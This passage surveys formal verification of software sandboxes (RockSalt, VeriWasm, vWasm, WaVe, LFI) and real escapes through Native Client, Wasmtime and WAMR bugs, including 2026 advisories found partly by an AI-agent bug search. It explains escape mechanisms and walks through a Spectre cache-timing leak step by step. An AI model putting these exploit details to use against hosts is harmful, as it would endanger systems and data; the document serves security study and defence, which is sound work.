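In *Efficient, Verifiable Binary Sandboxing for a CISC Architecture*, McCamant and Morrisett (2005) used ACL2, a tool for building and checking proofs, to verify PittSFIeld's rules. They wrote a simplified verifier and a simulator of an x86 processor, then proved that any program this verifier accepts stays confined on the simulator. Someone who had never used such a tool did this in less than two months.

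*RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) reports that the proof for PittSFIeld covered only seven instructions. The proof did not cover the real verifier, a Perl script that read a disassembler's text output. Other researchers later found several bugs in PittSFIeld's decoder.

RockSalt is a formally verified replacement for Native Client's verifier on 32-bit x86. It has fewer than 100 lines of C, compared with about 600 statements in Google's original, although Google's also handles floating-point instructions. RockSalt is short because its developers generated most of it as tables from a description of the x86 instructions. RockSalt uses these tables to recognize ordinary instructions, direct jumps and masked jumps, and rejects everything else. It checked a program compiled from about 200,000 lines of C in 0.24 seconds, while Google's verifier took 0.90 seconds. ARMor, an earlier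 formally verified system for ARM, needed about 2.5 hours for a program of 300 instructions.

Morrisett and colleagues used Coq, another proof tool, to show that a guest at a checked instruction always reaches another checked instruction within two steps, without changing its code or its segment registers. Most instructions need one step, but a masked jump needs two because the guest must run both the mask and the jump.

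Their processor model describes what more than 70 instructions do. They compared it with a real processor on over 10 million executed instructions, but this missed a wrong bit in a rare form of `mov`. They found the mistake only when they failed to prove that no sequence of bytes could stand for two different instructions.

RockSalt's proof covers the Coq version of its verifier. The developers translated it into C by hand, so the C version could contain a mistake that the proof would not reveal. They tested the C version on more than 2,000 randomly generated programs, and it always agreed with Google's verifier.

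### Checking a WebAssembly compiler's output

Native Client's compiler keeps each guard next to the instruction it protects. WebAssembly compilers often optimize code after inserting checks, so a check may end up far from the memory access it protects, or be removed because an earlier one makes it redundant. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* ("trust, but verify"; Johnson, Thien and colleagues, 2021) presents VeriWasm, a verifier that can account for these changes. It checks x86-64 code from Lucet, a WebAssembly compiler used by the cloud company Fastly.

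VeriWasm goes through each function and records what it knows about the registers and the stack. For example, Lucet might translate a load from linear memory into:

```
mov eax, eax
mov rsi, [rdi + rax + 0x48]
```

At the start of a function, `rdi` holds the base of linear memory, and VeriWasm treats the other registers as unknown. The first instruction clears the upper 32 bits of `rax`, although it seems to do nothing, so VeriWasm records that `rax` is below 2³². The load adds two numbers below 2³² to the base, which keeps it within the 8 GB that Lucet reserves for each memory. Without the first instruction, `rax` would still be unknown and VeriWasm would reject the function.

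VeriWasm also checks stack and global variable accesses, checks the targets of jumps and calls, and verifies that functions return to their callers. It does not check WebAssembly's requirement that a function called through a pointer have the right type. A call with the wrong type can make the guest misbehave, but the other checks still confine it.

Johnson and colleagues proved in Coq that VeriWasm's analysis never accepts an unsafe program. They modelled a simplified language of 19 instructions that can express the code Lucet produces, rather than x86-64 itself. While working on the proof, they found four serious flaws in an early version of VeriWasm. One was that it relied on called functions to restore certain registers, which a malicious function might not do. VeriWasm now discards its information about the registers after every call.

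VeriWasm caught all 11 bugs in a test set taken from earlier sandboxes and old versions of Lucet. It accepted all 119 real modules tested, including 103 from Fastly's customers. The median time per module was 1.7 seconds, but one took about three minutes. That is fast enough to check a nightly build, but too slow for a browser that compiles code while the user waits.

VeriWasm's proof does not cover the disassembler or the translation from x86-64 into a simplified language. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) reports that VeriWasm missed a sandbox escape in Lucet and Wasmtime because VeriWasm's specification handled signed numbers incorrectly.

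### Proving the compiler

Another approach is to prove that the compiler always produces confined code, but proving an entire optimizing compiler correct takes a lot of work. The proof for CompCert, a verified C compiler, took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq, according to Johnson and colleagues.

Bosamiya and colleagues avoided much of this work in vWasm, their compiler from WebAssembly to x86-64, by proving only that its output stays in the sandbox. A bug in vWasm might make a program calculate the wrong answer, but the program would still be confined. The compiler has three stages:

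1. The front end translates WebAssembly into an internal form and optimizes it. It needs no proof, because the next stage makes any code safe.
2. The sandboxing stage adds the necessary masks and checks. The proof covers this stage.
3. The printer writes the result as assembly code. It has no proof, so the host has to trust it.

The theorem applies to every program the sandboxing stage produces, even from malicious input. If the program starts in a safe state, it never accesses anything outside its allowed memory. The proof also shows that the program cannot jump past a check. Bosamiya and colleagues wrote the proof in F*, a language for programs and proofs, using a model of the small part of x86-64 that vWasm needs. A verifier such as VeriWasm needs a more complicated model because it must handle whatever instructions someone else's compiler emits.

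Where possible, vWasm masks an out-of-range address, although the WebAssembly standard requires a trap. Programs compiled with vWasm ran faster than in an interpreter but slower than with ordinary compilers.

The same researchers built a second compiler, rWasm, that needs no new proof. It translates WebAssembly into Rust, which the Rust compiler then turns into machine code. Rust requires the keyword `unsafe` for operations that could break memory safety, and rWasm's output includes a line that makes the compiler reject any code containing that keyword. If rWasm mistranslates a program, the result either fails to compile or stays within Rust's memory rules.

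In benchmarks by Bosamiya and colleagues, rWasm was competitive with other WebAssembly engines and sometimes faster. But the host has to trust the whole Rust compiler, which nobody has proved correct. The researchers call rWasm "informally" proven safe. Its security rests on Rust's wide use and on the Rust developers' practice of treating any hole in the language's safety rules as a security bug.

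Researchers have verified the rules that Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, uses to choose machine instructions. Each rule replaces an operation in the compiler's internal code, such as an addition, with instructions for a particular processor. A wrong rule can make the guest calculate a bad address and escape the sandbox. The work appeared in an initial paper and a follow-up, according to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) from the Bytecode Alliance, the organization behind Wasmtime. The Alliance says in one place that the whole code generator "has been formally verified", but its more detailed account mentions only these rules.

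### A verified runtime

A perfectly confined guest can still do damage if the runtime carries out a request it should refuse. In 2023, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, in *WaVe*, presented a WebAssembly runtime whose proof covers three properties:

- The runtime reads and writes only the guest's linear memory on the guest's behalf.
- The guest can access only files in its assigned directory.
- The guest can connect only to network addresses on a list it cannot change.

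WaVe has about 7,300 lines of Rust and implements the 45 calls in WASI. Its developers checked it with Prusti, which proves that Rust code meets written conditions. When a guest asks to delete a directory, for example, WaVe has to copy the name out of linear memory, check that the path stays inside the guest's directory, and then call the operating system. Prusti rejects the code unless it can prove that the name lies in the guest's memory and that the path has passed the check. Wasmer, another runtime, once checked the path correctly but then gave the operating system the original, unchecked path, a mistake that would keep WaVe from compiling.

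WaVe's proof depends on the verifier Prusti, 43 lines that define the security policy, and 567 lines that describe what Linux and macOS system calls do. The host must trust all three, although Johnson and colleagues describe the runtime as completely removed from the trusted computing base. They tested the system call descriptions by fuzzing and found no errors. They also found WaVe's speed comparable to Wasmtime's.

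WaVe's proof assumes that the compiled guest is already confined, which VeriWasm or vWasm is meant to establish. It also assumes that the guest's directory contains no special files such as Linux's `/proc/self/mem`, which lets a program read and write its own process's memory.

### An invariant for LFI

Sotoudeh and Yedidia verified LFI for ARM64 with much less manual work. They wanted a proof because earlier versions of LFI's verifier had accepted unsafe programs. The developers hadn't realized that some permitted instructions changed registers in unexpected ways.

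The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true when the guest starts and remains true after every instruction. The invariant is about 20 lines long and is the only part of the proof that a person has to supply for a particular sandbox.

The verified version keeps the base in `x21` and guarded addresses in `x18`, which correspond to `x27` and `x28` in the current version. In the simpler of the two variants they verified, the runtime leaves 4 GiB unmapped on each side of the region. If B is the base, the invariant states:

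- `x21` holds B, which is a multiple of 2³² and never changes.
- `x18` and the stack pointer `sp` are at least B − 2²⁷ and less than B + 2³² + 2²⁷.
- The program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, is at least B and less than B + 2³².
- `x30`, the return address, is also between those two limits, or is one of three addresses where the runtime accepts calls.

The second condition lets the two registers point up to 128 MiB (2²⁷ bytes) outside the region. This is necessary because some instructions use a pointer and then change it. For example, `ldr x0, [sp], #-8` reads from the address in `sp` and then subtracts 8 from `sp`. If `sp` was at the start of the region, it now points 8 bytes before the region, and the next read through `sp` hits an unmapped page and stops the guest.

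Sotoudeh and Yedidia then prove that if the invariant holds before any instruction the verifier accepts, no access outside the region succeeds while that instruction runs, and afterwards either the guest has stopped or the invariant still holds. The result therefore covers programs of any length.

### The proof for one guard

The guard `add x18, x21, w5, uxtw` adds the lower 32 bits of `x5` to the base. The proof assumes that the invariant holds, but `x5` may contain any value.

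1. The guard does not read or write memory, so it cannot make a forbidden access.
2. The new value of `x18` is B + (`x5` mod 2³²). The remainder is between 0 and 2³² − 1, so `x18` is between B and B + 2³² − 1. This is within the permitted range.
3. The guard does not change `x21`, `sp` or `x30`, so their conditions still hold.
4. The program counter increases by 4. It either stays in the region or reaches B + 2³², where the memory is unmapped and the guest stops.

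A computer can check the same problem by searching for a counterexample with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Given a description of the instruction and the invariant, the solver searches for a starting state that satisfies the invariant but leads to a violation. No such state exists for this guard. For `mov x18, x5`, which the verifier rejects, the solver could return B = 0x500000000 and `x5` = 0.

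### All 4.3 billion encodings

An ARM64 instruction is 32 bits long, so there are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible encodings. Sotoudeh and Yedidia's system goes through all of them:

1. It asks the LFI verifier whether it accepts the encoding, and skips those it rejects.
2. It uses Arm's formal description of the processor to work out how the instruction changes registers and memory.
3. It turns those changes into logical formulas and adds the invariant.
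4. It asks the solver for a counterexample.

The solver took about 20 hours to check each variant of LFI on a machine with 160 processor cores. The second variant packs the regions closely together and allows `x18` and `sp` to point at most 8 KiB outside a region. The solver found no counterexample for either variant, and so no bugs in the verifier.

It did reveal that LFI's written specification was unclear about how calls to the runtime work and what memory surrounds the first and last regions. Someone writing a new runtime from the specification might therefore leave out a guard area that the proof requires.

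A single memory access can touch several bytes, some unmapped and some belonging to the host. Such an access is safe only if the processor stops at an unmapped byte before reaching the host's bytes. Sotoudeh and Yedidia found no firm guarantee that Arm processors do this, so they proved that accepted instructions are safe even if the processor always accesses every mapped byte before stopping.

LFI's proof tests the real verifier's result for each instruction encoding, including any errors its decoder causes. RockSalt's proof instead covers a Coq program that someone then rewrote in C. LFI's proof still assumes that the verifier applies the same test to every instruction in a guest.

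### Why x86-64 is harder

The search is possible because LFI's verifier can check each ARM64 instruction on its own. If safety depended on pairs of instructions, there would be 2⁶⁴ combinations to check. The 2024 version had one such dependency, an exception for small changes to the stack pointer. The developers removed it and found little effect on speed.

On x86-64, LFI's verifier cannot so easily check instructions one at a time, because it has to check a computed jump together with the instruction that masks its target. Many instructions also contain a constant, and an instruction with a 32-bit constant has 2³² versions that differ only in the constant. Sotoudeh and Yedidia consider it infeasible to check every permitted instruction and sequence separately.

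They suggest giving the solver an unknown constant, so that one query covers every value the constant could have. They had not yet built this for x86-64. They expect their existing method to work on RISC-V, another processor design, because LFI's verifier can check instructions one at a time there too.

### What the proofs leave out

The table lists what each proof covers and the main parts that could still be wrong. The tools that check the proofs also have to be correct.

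| System | What the proof covers | Model | What the host still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PittSFIeld | rules and a simplified verifier | simulator for a few x86 instructions | real verifier and runtime |
| RockSalt | verifier written in Coq | part of 32-bit x86, without floating point | translation into C, C compiler and runtime |
| VeriWasm | analysis of compiled code | 19 simplified instructions | disassembler, translation into those instructions, and runtime |
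| vWasm | sandboxing stage of the compiler | small part of x86-64 | printer, assembler and host functions |
| rWasm | no machine-checked proof | none | Rust compiler and host functions |
| WaVe | runtime | descriptions of system calls | policy, those descriptions and the guest's confinement |
| LFI | verifier's decision on each ARM64 instruction | Arm's formal description | runtime and the tools that interpret Arm's description |

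None of these proofs covers a whole system. A host could combine WaVe with VeriWasm, but someone would also have to show that the two fit together. VeriWasm assumes, for instance, that `rdi` holds the base address of linear memory when a function starts, so the runtime must put that address there. LFI's proof also assumes that the runtime sets up the unmapped areas correctly and handles requests safely.

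The proofs also leave out interactions between threads. RockSalt's processor model has no concurrency or interrupts, and WaVe's proof assumes one thread per guest. Sotoudeh and Yedidia were not studying races, and their tools could not process the parts of Arm's description that deal with atomic instructions, so they removed those parts. LFI keeps guarded addresses in registers, where another thread cannot directly change them, but another thread might change a request while the runtime is handling it.

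The processor models describe the results of finished instructions. Real processors also execute instructions speculatively, before they know whether the program will need them. They discard the results of a wrong guess, but speculative execution can still leave traces that reveal secret data. A proof that a guest never reads the host's memory can therefore be correct even though the guest learns what is there. Bosamiya and colleagues exclude speculative execution and other side channels from their guarantee.

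The proofs exclude hardware attacks such as rowhammer. Every proof about machine code assumes that the processor follows its model and that memory keeps the values written to it.

A proof can also become outdated when developers change the program. The model used to verify Cranelift's rules did not include changes made in Wasmtime 32. One of those changes introduced a critical flaw, which the updated model detects. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to run the verification automatically whenever someone changes the rules.

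Parts of LFI have also changed since its proof, including its reserved registers and the location of its table of runtime addresses, so the published result does not necessarily apply to the current version. But the method is automatic, so the developers can update the invariant and rerun the search, which should take about a day on similar hardware.

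## Escapes through bugs in verifiers, compilers and runtimes

In 2009, Google invited the public to break Native Client. More than 600 people took part, and the judges chose five winning teams, according to Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009). Mark Dowd of IBM and the independent researcher Ben Hawkes came first with 12 valid issues. The second-place team reported three, all memory-handling mistakes such as deleting the same object twice.

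### What broke in Native Client

Hawkes (2009), in *Exploiting Native Client*, described five of the winning team's bugs:

| Part that failed | Error |
|---|---|
| Browser plug-in | A calculation involving shared memory overflowed, so a web page could run its own code in the browser. |
| Browser plug-in | The plug-in treated one type of data as another. |
| Verifier | It overlooked prefixes on some jumps. |
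| Verifier and trampoline | A guest could change a processor setting that the runtime relied on. |
| Runtime | Guests could misuse the calls for mapping and unmapping memory. |

An instruction prefix can change where an x86 jump goes. Native Client's verifier checked for prefixes on jumps with one-byte opcodes but not on conditional jumps with two-byte opcodes, so a guest could jump to an address of its choice in the runtime.

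The processor setting was the direction flag, which determines whether x86 instructions that copy blocks of memory run up or down through addresses. Guests could set it, and the trampoline did not clear it when a guest called the runtime. The runtime then copied data backwards and overwrote memory it should not have touched. Clearing the flag on every entry to the runtime prevents this.

### Implementation errors or a design flaw

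Google concluded that the contest had exposed bugs in the implementation but no fundamental flaw in the design. It took this as evidence that Native Client could become safe enough for widespread use, and said it was adding more protection, including the outer sandbox.

The security researcher Dave Aitel disagreed. In *The inability to deliver a secure implementation is an architectural flaw* (2009), he argued that the contest had shown only that people could find many bugs with little effort. He compared Google's wording to a 2008 article about NetTop, a system that used virtual machines to separate data at different levels of secrecy. Seven analysts had studied NetTop for ten weeks and found no "show-stopping flaws", but Aitel considered this far too little testing. He advised against building what nobody can reasonably build securely, because doing so leads to an endless "advisory treadmill"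 of flaws and fixes.

Flake (2009) replied on the same mailing list that Native Client's design would make other bugs easier to exploit. Its verifier guarantees that guest code is safe only if execution enters it at the start of a bundle, but an attacker who has already taken control of the host through another bug can jump anywhere, including into the middle of a guest's instructions. Attackers could therefore use Native Client to place useful code in the host's process.

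Later evidence supports Google's view of the rules for guest code. Morrisett and colleagues proved that a verifier enforcing the same kind of rules keeps a guest confined. The verifier bugs found in the contest needed only small corrections. Hawkes wrote that the inner sandbox was "not yet broken". He presumably meant its design, since his team had found bugs in the verifier.

But the contest was weak evidence that Native Client as a whole would be safe, because a guest can escape through any part of the host that handles its requests. Wasmtime's record in 2026 shows that Aitel was closer to the truth on this point. LFI's developers later did something similar to what he advised when they removed a special rule for the stack pointer so that they could check every instruction separately.

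### Earlier compiler errors in Cranelift and Lucet

A WebAssembly engine usually runs its compiler's output without checking it, so a single wrong instruction can allow an escape. In 2021, such an error in Cranelift affected both Wasmtime and Lucet. The compiler should have extended a guest's 32-bit address to 64 bits by filling the upper half with zeros, but under certain conditions it treated the address as a signed number, which turns large values into negative ones.

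Suppose linear memory starts at 0x500000000 and the guest uses the address 0x80000000:

```
filled with zeros       0x500000000 + 2 GiB = 0x580000000
treated as signed       0x500000000 - 2 GiB = 0x480000000
```

According to *CVE-2021-32629* in OSV, a public database of software flaws, a guest could access addresses up to 2 GiB before the start of its memory. This appears to be the error that VeriWasm missed because its specification handled signed numbers incorrectly.

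A second error, in 2023, affected Wasmtime's default settings on x86-64. Programs often multiply an array index by eight, which the compiler does by shifting it three bits to the left. WebAssembly requires the result to fit in 32 bits, so any higher bits should be discarded. Cranelift merged the shift into the load instruction, which uses 64-bit arithmetic and kept the higher bits. OSV's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* (2023) explains that guests could therefore use 35-bit addresses instead of the 33 bits the engine was designed for, reaching up to 32 GiB from the start of linear memory, well beyond the guard pages. The developers removed the faulty merging rules, and GitLab's advisory database shows that Cranelift then did the shift in a separate 32-bit instruction.

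### Wasmtime's advisories of April 9, 2026

By 2026, Wasmtime was one of the most heavily tested WebAssembly engines. Its developers had been fuzzing it around the clock since at least 2022, according to *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022). They had written it in Rust, audited the libraries it used and verified some of the rules in its compiler, Cranelift.

In March and April 2026, developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego spent three weeks searching Wasmtime for bugs with language models. They built a system of several AI agents that looked for possible bugs in the source code, then tried to confirm each one by producing a working example. They concentrated on the code generators in Cranelift and Winch and on the part of the runtime that uses `unsafe` Rust.

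On April 9, the Bytecode Alliance published 12 security advisories for Wasmtime, the most it had ever released at once for the project. The AI search found 11 of them, and a user found the other during ordinary use. Two were critical, which doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history.

| Part that failed | Advisories from the AI search | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| Winch | 4, one critical | guest reads or writes host memory |
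| Cranelift | 2, one critical | guest reads or writes host memory |
| String conversion between components | 3 | host reads or writes outside a guest's memory |
| Conversion of another component type | 1 | host crashes |
| Memory pooling | 1 | guest reads data left by an earlier guest |

Wasmtime uses the Winch compiler only if the host selects it. Winch's critical flaw came from assuming that the upper half of a register was zero when it might not be. In the first working example, on ARM64, a guest could reach 32 KiB before the start of its linear memory or about 4 GiB after that start. The same assumption existed on x86-64, but it may not have been exploitable there.

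One of the string flaws was a missing check on the address that a component supplies for incoming text. The engine could therefore write the text up to 4 GiB from the start of that component's memory. With Wasmtime's default settings, the write hit an unmapped page and crashed the host. If the host had reserved less address space and removed the guard pages, the write could have damaged the host's data or another guest's. The developers had fuzzed conversions of valid strings but not invalid ones, and wrote that fuzzing invalid strings could conceivably have found all three flaws.

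Memory pooling speeds up guest creation by reusing memory from earlier guests. The compiler and the pool used different conditions to determine whether they could rely on inaccessible pages. With an unusual combination of four settings, the compiler left out its bounds checks while the pool left old pages readable, so a new guest could read an earlier guest's data.

### One address checked and another used

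GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) describes the critical flaw in Cranelift. Like the 2023 bug, it involved merging a shift into a load, this time on ARM64. Cranelift should merge the two only when the shift is by a particular number of bits, but the rule checked that number incorrectly and so merged some shifts it should not have.

The engine calculated the address twice, once for the bounds check and once for the load, and only the second calculation used the faulty rule. Suppose the correct result wraps around to a small number:

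```
position checked     0x000000100
position loaded      0x900000100
```

The check passes because the first position is inside the guest's memory, but the load uses the second position, which can be in the host's memory. A guest could read and write any of the host's memory by choosing suitable values.

The flaw affected only guests with a 64-bit memory on hosts that had turned off Wasmtime's protection against Spectre attacks, which exploit speculative execution. Cranelift does not generate the faulty kind of load while that protection is on. Julia's *Wasmtime*, an advisory for users of the Julia programming language, notes that the protection is on by default, so hosts with default settings were safe. Once updated, the formal model of Cranelift's rules detected this flaw.

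Neither critical flaw affected hosts that used Cranelift on x86-64. That combination is tested the most because it has historically been the most common in production. ARM64 had no continuous fuzzing, mainly because Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which Wasmtime uses, has no ARM64 machines. The Alliance did not know whether fuzzing would have found the ARM64 flaws.

### What the April search missed

The AI search produced fewer new findings after the first week and no new security issues after the second, but later advisories show that it had not found most of the serious bugs.

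On October 19, the Alliance disclosed two more critical flaws in Cranelift, each rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. One affected only ARM64, where Cranelift calculated a branch incorrectly if a `br_table` instruction listed more than about 256,000 destinations. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026) explains that a guest could then jump to code of its choice. The error probably needed such a large table because a conditional branch on ARM64 can reach only about 1 MiB, and 256,000 four-byte entries take up almost that much space.

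This flaw already existed during the April search. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that ARM64 hosts with the April updates were still vulnerable.

The other October flaw could affect any processor. Cranelift numbers the intermediate values in a function and stores each number in a limited number of bits. A very large function can have more values than those bits can represent. If the limit were 24 bits, for example, value number 16,777,221 would become number 5, and the compiler would use the wrong value. Released versions of Wasmtime gave no warning when this happened, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026).

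Wasmtime 43.0.0, released before the April advisories, did not have this second flaw. Version 36, which the Alliance supports for two years, had it until October. The developers had apparently fixed the flaw in newer versions without recognizing that it could allow an escape. The Alliance does not add fixes for ordinary bugs to older versions, so a host running an older version can remain exposed if developers misjudge a bug's importance.

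Another critical flaw in Cranelift followed on December 4. Some jump distances could overflow when they were close to the largest value an instruction can hold, according to OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026). The flaw affected every earlier version of Wasmtime, so the April search had missed it too. All three flaws involve values at the limits of their range. Fuzzers rarely produce functions large enough to reach those limits, and Cranelift's verified rules cover the choice of instructions, not how the compiler numbers values or measures jumps.

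stack.watch's *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime* counted 62 published vulnerabilities in Wasmtime in 2026 by late November, compared with three in all of 2025. It is unclear how many of the later ones language models found. The increase probably says more about how hard people were looking than about the quality of new code, since several of the worst flaws were old. The Hacker News wrote in October that Wasmtime's maintainers had reported no attacks using that month's two critical flaws.

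### Errors in the runtime

Most of the later flaws were in the runtime rather than the compilers. RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust software, lists 35 advisories for Wasmtime and its WASI libraries from October 14 to November 20. At least 22 of them describe ways to crash the host or use up its memory. These flaws don't let a guest escape the sandbox, but a guest that crashes its host also stops every other guest in the same process.

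Several flaws did give guests access to files they should not have had:

- In June, a guest could empty a file that it had permission only to read. The runtime did not treat emptying a file as writing to it, and the developers fixed this by adding one line.
- In July, a guest could overwrite read-only files by giving them a second name or moving them to a directory where it had more rights. The runtime had checked the permissions of the directories but not those of the files.
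- In October, guests on macOS and some Linux systems could leave their directory through a symbolic link if they added a slash to its name. With write access to any directory, a guest could read and change every file available to the host.
- In November, a path containing a Windows drive name led outside the guest's directory.

The October flaw was in a library that Wasmtime uses to keep paths inside a directory. Operating systems differ in how they treat a slash at the end of a link's name, so code that is safe on one system may not be safe on another. The verified runtime WaVe would rule out this escape only if its descriptions of system calls included how the operating system treats that slash.

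Another flaw, rated 9.4, was in Wasmtime's support for components that run several tasks at once. The runtime did not check what type of result a guest's callback function returned, so a hostile guest could write about 16 KB over the host's stack, including its return addresses.

The limit on running time also had a bug. After certain function calls, the compiled code lost the count of fuel the guest had already used. By nesting such calls, a guest could run for exponentially longer than its fuel should have allowed.

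### Other engines

In November 2026, the developers of WAMR, a smaller WebAssembly engine, fixed three memory errors described in stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance*:

- WAMR's fast interpreter reads a module twice, first to calculate how much memory it needs and then to write the translated code. The two passes could treat the same constants differently, so the second wrote more than the first had allowed for. This could corrupt the host's memory before any guest code ran.
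- When a guest waited for several events, WAMR checked that its memory had room for one result but could write many.
- WAMR accepted an invalid way of setting a global variable, which gave the guest up to 12 bytes left over from the host's stack.

The first error resembles Wasmtime's pooling flaw and the double reads that Bars and colleagues found in V8. In each case, two pieces of code made the same decision separately and could reach different results. Making the decision once and storing the result where the guest cannot change it avoids the problem.

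Software built on top of an engine can also have flaws. Underhill (2026), at *DEF CON 34*, reported that sandbox flaws in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs on WebAssembly, affected seven products.

### Which promised changes Wasmtime made

In April, the Bytecode Alliance promised to:

- look for a way to scan Wasmtime continuously with language models, and publish the Wasmtime-specific parts of its search system;
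- require an AI search before giving any new feature its highest level of support;
- explore fuzzing that checks whether invalid programs trap;
- investigate continuous fuzzing on ARM64;
- run the formal verification of Cranelift's rules after every change to them.

Continuous fuzzing on ARM64 had been missing since at least January 2024, when mnjdhl (2024), in *Continuous Fuzzing for aarch64*, said their team could help set it up and asked for guidance on the steps. Docs.rs' *wasmtime-cli 44.0.2*, the documentation for a version released in May 2026, still listed it as missing. It is unclear whether the Alliance has since added it or made the other changes.

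The Alliance has kept publishing fixes, taking version 36 from patch 7 in April to patch 24 in December. These fixes protect hosts that update promptly, but they also keep those hosts on the treadmill of constant updates that Aitel described. Version 24 lost support in August and received no fix for October's two critical flaws in Cranelift.

### A small verifier or a large compiler

Wasmtime has had many more published escapes than LFI, but this does not show that LFI is safer. Wasmtime has more users and features, and many more people have searched it for bugs. LFI has had no public bug-finding contest like Native Client's and no published AI search for bugs like Wasmtime's.

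The projects also count flaws differently. Wasmtime treats a host crash as a security issue, according to OSV's *JLSEC-2026-1349*, so many of its advisories do not involve an escape. It does not count wrong results that stay inside the sandbox. To count as a vulnerability, a bug must also affect a platform or feature with the highest level of support, according to Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?*. Wasmtime's documentation placed ARM64 one level lower because of missing fuzzing, but the Alliance still published advisories for it.

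Even small verifiers have had bugs. Native Client's verifier accepted dangerous jumps, PittSFIeld's had errors in its decoder, and early versions of LFI's accepted unsafe programs. An attacker needs only one such error to escape LFI, because they can write machine code directly instead of using LFI's compiler. Winch is a much simpler compiler than Cranelift, but it had four of the April flaws and Cranelift had two, probably because Winch is newer and had received less testing.

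The stronger argument for a verifier like LFI's is that people can check it completely. Sotoudeh and Yedidia tested its decision on every possible ARM64 instruction and found no errors. Nobody can do the same for Cranelift, which has to translate an unlimited variety of functions. At least two critical flaws remained in it after years of fuzzing and three weeks of AI search.

A correct verifier would reject the unsafe memory accesses and jumps that errors in Cranelift could produce. VeriWasm was designed to do this for Lucet, but it apparently missed the 2021 error, which shows that the verifier's own rules must also be correct.

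Neither approach removes the need for a carefully written runtime. Only about three of the 35 advisories on RustSec's list concern compiled code, though these include the two critical ones. Most of the others involve files, network requests, components or memory limits. LFI's runtime also handles files and imitates part of Linux, so it could contain similar errors, which a verifier that checks only the guest's instructions would not find.

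## Leaks and escapes through the processor and memory chips

Even with a correct verifier and compiler, a guest that obeys every rule can still read the host's data or escape if the hardware violates the assumptions behind those rules. Spectre attacks exploit the way processors guess which instructions come next. Rowhammer changes bits in memory without writing to them.

*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) distinguishes two guarantees. The first, "vanilla sandboxing", is that a program never accesses memory outside its sandbox. The second is stronger and also requires that nothing outside the sandbox affects what the program can measure, for example by timing its own memory accesses. The rules described so far are meant to provide the first guarantee.

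### How a checked load can leak

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in its cache, a small and fast memory. Reading from the cache takes a few cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. If a branch depends on a value that has not arrived yet, the processor predicts which way the branch will go and starts executing the instructions on that path, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache.

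An example in Cauligi, Guarnieri and colleagues (2022), in *A Turning Point for Verified Spectre Sandboxing*, works much like this code, where `X` is an array of 64 bytes and `length` is 64:

```
if index < length:
    value = X[index]
    other = Y[value * 64]
```

Suppose the byte 5,000 places after the start of `X` is a secret with the value 42. An attacker can find it as follows:

1. Run the code many times with valid indexes, so that the processor predicts that the check will succeed.
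2. Remove `length` and `Y` from the cache.
3. Run the code with index 5,000. While the processor waits for `length`, it loads the secret 42 and then `Y[2688]`, because 42 × 64 is 2,688.
4. When `length` arrives, the check fails. The processor discards both values but leaves the data around `Y[2688]` in the cache.
5. Time a read from each of the 256 places in `Y` that the code could have loaded. Only `Y[2688]` is fast, so the secret is 42.

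Caches typically store data in blocks of 64 bytes, so the multiplication gives each possible value its own block. If a failed check would stop the guest, the attacker can put the code inside another branch that the processor mispredicts, so that the failed check never takes effect.

WebAssembly has no instructions for emptying the cache or reading a precise clock. In *Swivel*, Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues (2021) added both to simplify their test attacks, but note that other researchers had already built substitutes in JavaScript.

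### Forcing an address instead of checking it

The attack works because the load does not have to wait for the comparison. A guard that calculates the address makes the load wait:

```
index = index AND 63
value = X[index]
```

The mask turns 5,000 into 8, and the load cannot start until the processor has the masked index, so this code reads one of the 64 bytes in `X` whatever the processor predicted earlier. The guards in the 1993 scheme and LFI confine accesses to a whole sandbox region in the same way, although their original purpose was to save the time comparisons take.

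WebAssembly requires an out-of-range access to trap, so an engine cannot simply mask the address. When Wasmtime has to check an address explicitly, it adds a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a condition is true. If the check fails, the move replaces the address with zero. *Implement Spectre mitigations for tab...* (cfallin, 2022) explains that the processor does not predict the outcome of this instruction, so if it mispredicts the check and runs the load anyway, the load goes to address zero instead of the host's data.

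Most 32-bit memories in Wasmtime have no check to bypass, because the engine relies on reserved address space instead.

A guard also depends on the registers it uses. Cauligi and colleagues give an example in which a compiler temporarily needs the register that holds the base of linear memory:

```
if condition:
    save base on the stack
    base = A
if not condition:
    B = load from base + 24
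```

In normal execution only one of the two blocks runs. A processor that mispredicts can run both, and then the load uses the guest's number `A` as its base. Reserving a register for the base, as LFI does, prevents this.

### Mispredicted jumps

Processors also predict where computed jumps and returns will go, and a guard does not stop a wrong prediction. In LFI, the guard puts a safe address in `x28` before the jump, but the processor can predict the target before it has calculated `x28`. It may then speculatively run code from anywhere in the process, including from just after a guard or, on x86, from the middle of an instruction.

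Disselkoen and colleagues tested an attack on each of three predictors, using guests compiled with Lucet.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Test attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional branch predictor | whether a branch is taken | skip the check on a function-table index and use a value beyond the table as a function's address |
| Branch target buffer | where a computed jump goes | make a jump land after the bounds check on a memory access |
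| Return stack buffer | where a return goes | make a return go to code that leaks the guest's data |

The predictors use only part of a jump's address to find its entry, so two jumps in different programs can share an entry. An attacker can use this to influence predictions for jumps in code they do not control. Disselkoen and colleagues therefore distinguish three threats. In a breakout, a guest's own mispredicted code reads outside the sandbox. In sandbox poisoning, a guest makes another guest mispredict and leak its own data. In host poisoning, a guest makes the host mispredict and leak the host's data. Confining addresses does not prevent poisoning, because the victim reads only memory it is allowed to read.

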